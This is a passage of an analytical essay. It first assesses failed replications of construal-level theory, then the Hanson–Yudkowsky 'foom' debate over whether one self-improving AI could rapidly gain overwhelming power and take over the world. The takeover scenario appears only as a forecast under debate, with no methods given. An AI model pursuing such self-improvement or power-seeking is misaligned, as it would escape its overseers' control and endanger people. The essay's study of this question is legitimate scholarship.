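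The two explanations lead to different advice. Suppose Ann still thinks that a year at university raises earnings by 12%, and Bob still says 2%. If the self–other explanation is right, Ann should look at herself from further away, and ask what she would make of a stranger with a degree who gave the same figure. If the abstract-topic explanation is right, she should think about the topic in more detail, for example by asking which courses people take, which jobs they get afterwards, and how much pay they give up while studying.

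Each remedy could worsen the problem the other is meant to fix. If Ann studies the details alone, she will have even more reasons that Bob hasn't seen, and by the 2009 account she may then take his figure less seriously. If she thinks of herself as one graduate among millions, she may start thinking about education in general terms, which the later account treats as the cause of the disagreement.

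Looking closer is also not always possible. A commenter, Khoth, wrote that it is easy to dismiss an objection by saying the free market will deal with it, until one has to think about how. Another reader replied that a main reason to support free markets is that they are too complex for anyone to work out in detail.

An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by varying the person and the topic independently. People might disagree with a sister or a stranger, about parking on their own street or national transport policy. The self–other explanation predicts that they will give the sister's view more weight than the stranger's on either topic, while the abstract-topic explanation predicts that they will give either person's view more weight on parking than on national policy. Ledgerwood's experiments varied only how people thought about the topic, and the other person was always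 a stranger.

### Whether distance makes people think abstractly

Both explanations borrow from construal-level theory, which holds that psychological distance makes people think abstractly. For years the published evidence for this looked strong. Soderberg, Callahan, Kochersberger and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of psychological distance on abstraction*, combined 310 results from 125 studies and found a medium-sized effect. But a summary of published studies can mislead if researchers mostly publish their successes. Schimmack (2022), in *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit*, reported that the theory's inventor came 17th of 19 in his ranking of New York University professors by how replicable their published work appeared to be. He also found clear statistical evidence that questionable practices had inflated the number of significant results.

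Maier and colleagues (2024) reanalysed Soderberg's data with a method that corrects for selective publication, and estimated that the effect of distance on abstraction was close to zero. But Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* warns that the method averages over several models, including one that assumes no effect, and so can pull a real effect toward zero. New experiments are more informative because they do not require guessing what went unpublished.

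The largest is by Calderon and colleagues, with 11,775 people tested by 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. They used a questionnaire called the Behavior Identification Form, which gives two descriptions of each of a series of everyday activities. "Locking a door", for example, can be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". The first describes how one does it and the second why, and a person's score is the number of "why" descriptions they choose. The researchers repeated one published experiment on time and one on space. They found no suitable experiments to repeat for social distance and likelihood, so they adapted the designs of the first two.

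The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between the distant and near groups. A positive number means the distant group chose more abstract descriptions, as the theory predicts.

| Distance | Near and distant versions | Original effect | Effect in 2026 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | doing the activities tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | a new home just outside one's own city or a distant one | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
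| Social | a similar or a dissimilar person doing the activities | no original | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
| Likelihood | a 95% or a 5% chance of having to help a friend move | no original | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

The original experiment on time had 32 participants and the one on space had 68. Only the effect of time went in the predicted direction with an interval that excluded zero, and it was tiny. People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.09 for people who imagined tomorrow. An experiment would need almost 5,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small, while the median experiment in the earlier literature had 70.

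The 2009 argument depends most on social distance, since it assumes that people think more abstractly about those who are distant from them. In this experiment, a 24-year-old British woman might imagine Hannah, who is 26 and shares her background and some of her interests, or Paul, who is 44 and shares neither. People chose more abstract descriptions for the similar person, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

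The questionnaire seems to explain this reversal. Its abstract descriptions are usually more flattering than its concrete ones. For "resisting temptation", the choice is between "saying 'no'" and "showing moral courage", and people may have chosen the more flattering one for someone like themselves. When Calderon and colleagues adjusted for how flattering the descriptions were, the effect of social distance fell to 0.006, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.07, leaving no sign that people think either more or less abstractly about dissimilar people.

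This does not directly test Hanson's claim about reasons and traits. Participants did not compare anyone with themselves, and they described actions like locking a door rather than explaining anyone's beliefs. The questionnaire also does not fit his argument well, because it counts seeing an action's purpose as abstract thinking, and a purpose is more like a reason than a trait. Someone who saw purposes in a friend's actions and only movements in a stranger's would be treating the two much as Hanson expects, but would score as thinking more abstractly about the friend.

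Hanson loses support for the claim that distance causes us to explain ourselves and others differently, which was his main addition to Shermer's earlier description. That difference could still exist for another reason, such as the reliance on introspection that Pronin described.

### The defence of the theory

Defenders of construal-level theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the 2026 results. They objected that many participants were inattentive or were not native speakers of the study's language, that some translations changed the meaning, and that the manipulations of distance were confusing, weak or mixed up with how flattering the descriptions were. They also said that the researchers had not checked the manipulations they actually used. They reanalysed some of the data, ran a new experiment, and found an effect of distance in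 time.

The complaint about flattering descriptions is justified, and Calderon and colleagues themselves call for a measure without this problem. Others carry less weight. Leaving out the roughly 17% of participants who failed a question about what they had read hardly changed the estimates, although the interval for time then just included zero. Calderon and colleagues found no sign that the results varied by country or language. The questionnaire can also detect a change in abstraction, since scores differed by 1.42 standard deviations in their earlier tests when they directly told people to imagine events abstractly or concretely.

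A small effect of time remains plausible. In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, a preregistered study by Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, 485 students spent a minute imagining their lives either tomorrow or a year from now. The difference on the same questionnaire was 0.28, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.46. That interval overlaps slightly with the one in the 2026 study, so an effect of a little over 0.1 would be compatible with both. However, Sánchez and her colleagues also list an unpublished experiment with 897 people in which the effect went the other way, at −0.18.

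The problems also extend beyond one questionnaire. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports attempts to replicate 20 randomly selected published studies of the theory, using samples two and a half times as large, with 6,513 people in total. Nineteen failed to replicate. The average correlation was below 0.10, significantly smaller than in the originals.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, a second commentary on the 2026 study, asks how psychologists should revise theories as evidence accumulates, rather than declaring the theory a success or a failure. For Hanson's purposes, it helps to separate the theory's claim that distance makes people think abstractly from its claim that abstract thinking changes their judgments, for example by making them less open to a stranger's opinion. Calderon and colleagues tested only the first claim.

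The abstract-topic explanation does not need the first claim if people think abstractly about big political questions for other reasons, such as having little information. Ledgerwood's direct manipulations of abstract thinking would then still support this explanation, but the version that varied distance in time would be harder to interpret. Hanson would also have less reason to expect people to disagree more about a topic just because it is far in the future.

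His argument about social image depends even less on the psychology of distance. A voter who is wrong about immigration suffers almost no harm from the mistake and may please friends by making it. This is true whether the voter thinks about immigration abstractly or in detail. If this is why disputes last, we should expect people to listen to each other more when being wrong would harm them, however distant the topic.

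## The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky over sudden AI takeoff

When Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about AI in late 2008, both knew Aumann's theorem and believed that two rational people should not agree to disagree. After a month of posts and comments, they still disagreed. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the exchange, a live debate from June 2011, and some later posts. Hanson wrote "Abstract/Distant Future Bias" in the middle of the exchange and "Disagreement Is Near-Far Bias" about a month after it ended.

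### What they disagreed about

"Foom" was their word for a very fast, local rise of one AI system to overwhelming capability through self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to redesign itself would use each improvement to find the next, and might overtake the rest of the world in weeks or even hours, though he said his argument would still hold if the rise took two years. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to speed up growth, until the economy doubled in a week to a month, but he thought many competing teams would share the gains. He put the chance that one hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

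Yudkowsky summarized part of his argument by asking what happens if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months and computers start doing the research. Suppose the first doubling takes 18 months, and the researchers are programs that work twice as fast after each doubling. The doublings then take 18, 9, 4.5 months and so on, so any number of them fit into three years. But if each doubling also requires twice as much research as the one before, the two effects cancel, and every doubling takes 18 months.

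Hanson objected that anyone can predict an explosion by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out diminishing returns. Usually, he wrote, dozens of factors change together and several speed each other up, yet overall growth is still exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzees' but vastly more powerful, so the returns to better minds had apparently not diminished by the human level. Hanson thought this comparison was far from sufficient.

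Even very fast growth need not be local, that is, concentrated in one project. In "Wrapping Up", on 7 December, Hanson called locality "the real sticking point". He distinguished an AI's architecture, meaning its basic design, from its content, the many smaller things it contains or has learned. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, developers can share it and no project will get far ahead. If a few insights into architecture matter most, one project might find them first. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was mostly architecture, but Hanson saw little sign of such insights in AI research, which seemed to him to recycle a few old ideas.

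### How to reason about something new

Hanson thought these differences came from the abstractions each man used. In "Test Near, Apply Far", he argued that theories are too easy to invent, so we should test them on subjects we know well before applying them to ones we don't. A company that doubts prediction markets should try them on topics that allow many similar forecasts in a short time before asking about the distant future. An astronomer who explains the voids in the distant universe by a new kind of matter should first look for that matter nearby. Hanson therefore relied on economists' models of growth, which many researchers had tested over decades, while Yudkowsky relied on his own ideas about optimisation, the ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities.

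In this post, "near" and "far" describe how much we know about a topic rather than two ways of thinking about it. But the advice would also suit someone stuck in far mode, who cannot get details about the future but can choose abstractions that have worked on detailed cases elsewhere.

In the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have predicted the arrival of human intelligence using only abstractions tested before it existed. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job.

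A more serious objection, in Yudkowsky's post "Underconstrained Abstractions", is that several theories can fit the past equally well and still lead to different predictions about the future. For example, Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, can be described as growth over time, as the result of rising investment, or as the work of researchers who think at a certain speed. The record hardly distinguishes these descriptions, because human researchers have always thought at about the same speed. But the descriptions lead to different predictions once the researchers are AIs running on the chips they design.

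Yudkowsky also suspected Hanson of applying the rule selectively. Hanson had offered his own paper on economic growth with machine intelligence as an early but promising attempt. Its machine workers became cheaper over time, but Yudkowsky found no discussion of what would happen if they thought faster than humans. He argued that speed matters separately from numbers, because ten thousand researchers working for one year cannot do the work of a hundred researchers working for a hundred years. He asked how many new assumptions a model could contain before Hanson would call it untested. Hanson replied that economists normally begin with a single quantity of labour that already includes speed, but he accepted that a model could reasonably treat speed differently for research.

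They discussed finding a referee. Hanson thought specialists in growth were best placed to judge which model had better support. Yudkowsky said he would not necessarily trust them, because all their professional experience was with humans. When Hanson suggested his colleague Garrett Jones, Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson and Jones had already discussed the issue.

### Whether each man saw reasons in himself and traits in the other

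The self–other explanation predicts that Hanson and Yudkowsky would each see his own view as the product of reasons and the other's as the product of interests, background and bias. Hanson's example in 2009 was education rather than AI. The commenter Hal had said that people tend to think they understand their opponents better than their opponents understand them, and he thought Hanson's exchange with Yudkowsky contained signs of this. Neither Hanson nor Hal worked through the rest of the exchange, where the evidence is mixed.

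Some remarks fit the prediction well. Hanson wrote in "Wrapping Up" that the foom scenario "seems quite flattering to Einstein wannabes", because it makes people with deep insights more valuable than they have ever been. In the 2011 debate he called the lone genius whose invention takes over the world "such an attractive fantasy". Yudkowsky replied to "Wrapping Up" the next day in "True Sources of Disagreement", where he found "a distinctly economic zeitgeist" in Hanson's picture of the future. It seemed to him that Hanson filled that future with sealed boxes that behave like people but cost less, and never asked what happens when someone opens a box and redesigns the mind inside. He also doubted that Hanson's rule about tested abstractions was his real reason for rejecting foom, though he allowed that the real reasons might be good.

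Most of the exchange is about growth, brains and software. Each man also tried to state the other's argument, and Yudkowsky warned that he might be misrepresenting the view he was criticising. He wrote that he had exhausted himself on a walk by asking why he believed what he did about AI. He suspected that emotion fuelled some of Hanson's objections, and admitted that Hanson could suspect the same of him. Hanson traced his own view partly to his habit of applying standard methods to unusual topics.

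None of this resolved the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson's 2009 argument can explain why, since he claims that people who look for their own bias wrongly conclude they have corrected for it. But one of them may also have looked carefully for his own bias and been right.

Yudkowsky described a similar mechanism in "The Mechanics of Disagreement", five weeks before Hanson's post. Suppose Ann has evidence that a fair coin landed heads and puts the probability of heads at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Bob hears this and answers 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. If he accepted her evidence at full strength, his own evidence must favour tails by 12 to 1, since 4 × 1/12 = 1/3, and she should adopt his figure. But suppose she knows that he counted her evidence as only 2 to 1, because he thinks she overrates it. His own evidence then favours tails by only 6 to 1. If she still trusts her original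 figure, her odds become 4 × 1/6 = 2/3, or 40%. (Yudkowsky gave 57% at this step, which does not follow from his numbers.) Ann and Bob now differ by 15 points, entirely because they disagree about how much weight Ann's evidence deserves.

Yudkowsky listed three ways people justify such a gap. They say the other person's arguments are clearly flawed, the other person has not taken theirs into account, or the other person is biased about whom to trust. He pointed out that creationists use all three against scientists.

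In 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the motion that the first to achieve an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. The audience had less reason than the speakers to favour either side. Before the debate, 45 people agreed with Yudkowsky, who supported the motion, and 40 with Hanson. Afterwards, 32 agreed with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson, so 20 fewer people took a side. Both speakers closed by restating their positions. The listeners may have given both sets of reasons similar weight, which the speakers could not do, but the moderator called the count "highly unscientific".

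### Whether the topic was too remote

According to the abstract-topic explanation, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed because both were thinking about AI in far mode. Hanson came close to saying this about Yudkowsky. In "Abstract/Distant Future Bias", he listed the mistakes people make about distant futures and then asked, "Sound familiar?" He did not name Yudkowsky, but the two were in the middle of their debate, so readers could easily guess whom he meant.

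Hanson had said that we neglect the prospect of a peaceful future full of quirky creatures. Yudkowsky objected that if a bias makes us believe A, B and C together, correcting for it means accepting that at least one of them may be false, not believing that all three are. Hanson answered that the bias probably keeps working after the first belief, so that we go on adding others that fit. That is a reason to doubt each belief separately, but it does not support its opposite.

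They agreed more readily about another bias. On 9 December Hanson suggested that because people care more about harm from villains than from accidents, they would worry too much about evil alien intent and too little about unintentional catastrophe. Yudkowsky said people kept asking him about terrorists building an AI, when they should have been asking how well-intentioned projects go wrong. He evidently did not think the bias explained his own fear.

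Both men used very simple theories where evidence ran out. Yudkowsky noted that a processor performing two billion steps a second completes about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. He considered this a narrow range, and argued that any AI that foomed would probably take less than a week or more than a century. He called the argument "pretty naive", and it is, because it treats powers of ten as roughly equally likely and assumes that thinking takes up most of the time, when an AI might have to wait for experiments or new chips. Hanson extrapolated from earlier jumps in growth, including the arrivals of humans, farming and industry. But he was less confident than we would expect of someone in far mode, since he put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

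If abstraction was the problem, a detailed case should have helped, but Hanson and Yudkowsky each found that the same well-documented case fit his theory. Hanson had begun with the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools partly to help them build better tools. The team introduced the mouse and an early form of hypertext but came nowhere near taking over the world, and Hanson asked why a self-improving AI should do better. Yudkowsky read part of Engelbart's 1962 paper and concluded that the tools had helped people write and edit, but not with the hidden mental work of having good ideas. He argued that an expected gain of 20% might therefore be only 2% in practice, too little to sustain further improvement, whereas an AI could improve the hidden work too.

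Remoteness may have done more harm in another way: because takeoff was remote, Hanson and Yudkowsky could measure different things. On 10 December, after a month of argument, Hanson wrote that an AI would need to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that this did not sound right for a single week. He imagined some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude to reach nanotechnology, and more after that. Hanson explained that he was counting total capacity to do things, something like economic output. People can leave a quantity this vague only while nobody has to measure it. But after the failed replications, there is little reason to think that distance itself made either man think abstractly. They may just have lacked data and had different training.

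### A diagnosis that fits both sides

Neither of Hanson's explanations can show who was right about foom. Suppose that thinking in far mode makes people expect a conflict with a powerful alien mind, whether or not one is coming. If Yudkowsky was thinking this way, his forecast is weaker evidence for foom, but it is not evidence against it. In Bayesian terms,

new odds of foom = old odds × P(bias | foom) / P(bias | no foom),

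and if the bias is equally likely in both cases, the odds stay the same.

The same diagnosis fits Hanson. His list of the features of far thinking includes relying on trends and theories, and his forecast relied on both. In 2012 Yudkowsky complained that Hanson had one favourite analogy, the farming and industrial revolutions, and that people who argue from analogies just keep choosing different ones. Hanson replied in 2013 that he took earlier jumps in growth only as "a useful, if weak" guide. The useful question is how weak a guide they are, and neither man can answer it by identifying the other's mode of thought.

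A diagnosis can also give people an excuse to stop arguing. Someone who thinks that foom appeals to would-be Einsteins may feel less need to find out how much architecture matters. In "Is That Your True Rejection?", Yudkowsky suggested that people might openly ask whether a stated reason is the real one, but let the other person consider the more embarrassing explanations privately. He had noticed that conversations degenerate quickly when people psychoanalyse each other in public.

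The self–other explanation is more useful when people apply it to themselves. Had Hanson and Yudkowsky done so, they would have had reason to give each other's estimates more weight. Averaging 1% and 10% would have brought both to 5.5%. They would then have agreed, but 5.5% could still have been wrong.

### What later evidence has settled

Some of their arguments led to predictions that people could check before any sudden takeoff. In 2023 a reader went through the collected debate and asked, for each prediction, whether Hanson's or Yudkowsky's followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

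| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | The reader's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts | a dead end | promising | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first | hand-coded AI | emulations of human brains | Yudkowsky, so far |
| Sharing what AIs have learned | hard | easier as designs converge | Hanson |
| Sharing improvements to AI designs | rare | common | Hanson |
| Source of progress | mostly algorithms | mostly computing power and content | Hanson |

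The reader thought Hanson had probably done a little better overall, a verdict that depended a good deal on the last question. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, but progress since 2012 had depended on enormous increases in computing power.

Other readers disputed several verdicts. One thought Yudkowsky had won the point about sharing learned content, because developers mostly train new systems from scratch. Another thought Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc showed that he expected each skill to need its own engineering, so the success of general learning methods should have surprised him. A third argued that researchers in 2008 would have made fast progress with today's papers, even without today's chips. One reviewer concluded that a prediction may have been more like astrology than forecasting if people still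 argue about whether it came true after its time has passed.

Yudkowsky has also said that he came off better than Hanson in the debate. In 2017 he pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. It used none of the accumulated human knowledge whose importance Hanson had stressed. Hanson called it a very small piece of evidence, since he had always expected that narrow tools could improve quickly. Language models later learned from a large share of everything people have written, which supports Hanson more. Yudkowsky counted GPT-3 in his own favour because it had a simple design and could do many things. He recalled having argued for this against Hanson, but the reader who scored the debate could not find a clear prediction of it there.

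All of these predictions concern the years before any foom, so none of them tests foom itself. One commenter on the scoring wanted to postpone judgment on most of them, because Yudkowsky expects a great deal to change by the time foom happens. It is still undecided whether one system would then leave all the others behind. In the 2011 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that if AI went from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability more quickly, and everything else kept its speed, the rise would be more likely to stay local. Applying this would require knowing how fast the leading project was improving compared with its rivals, not just how fast AI was improving overall.
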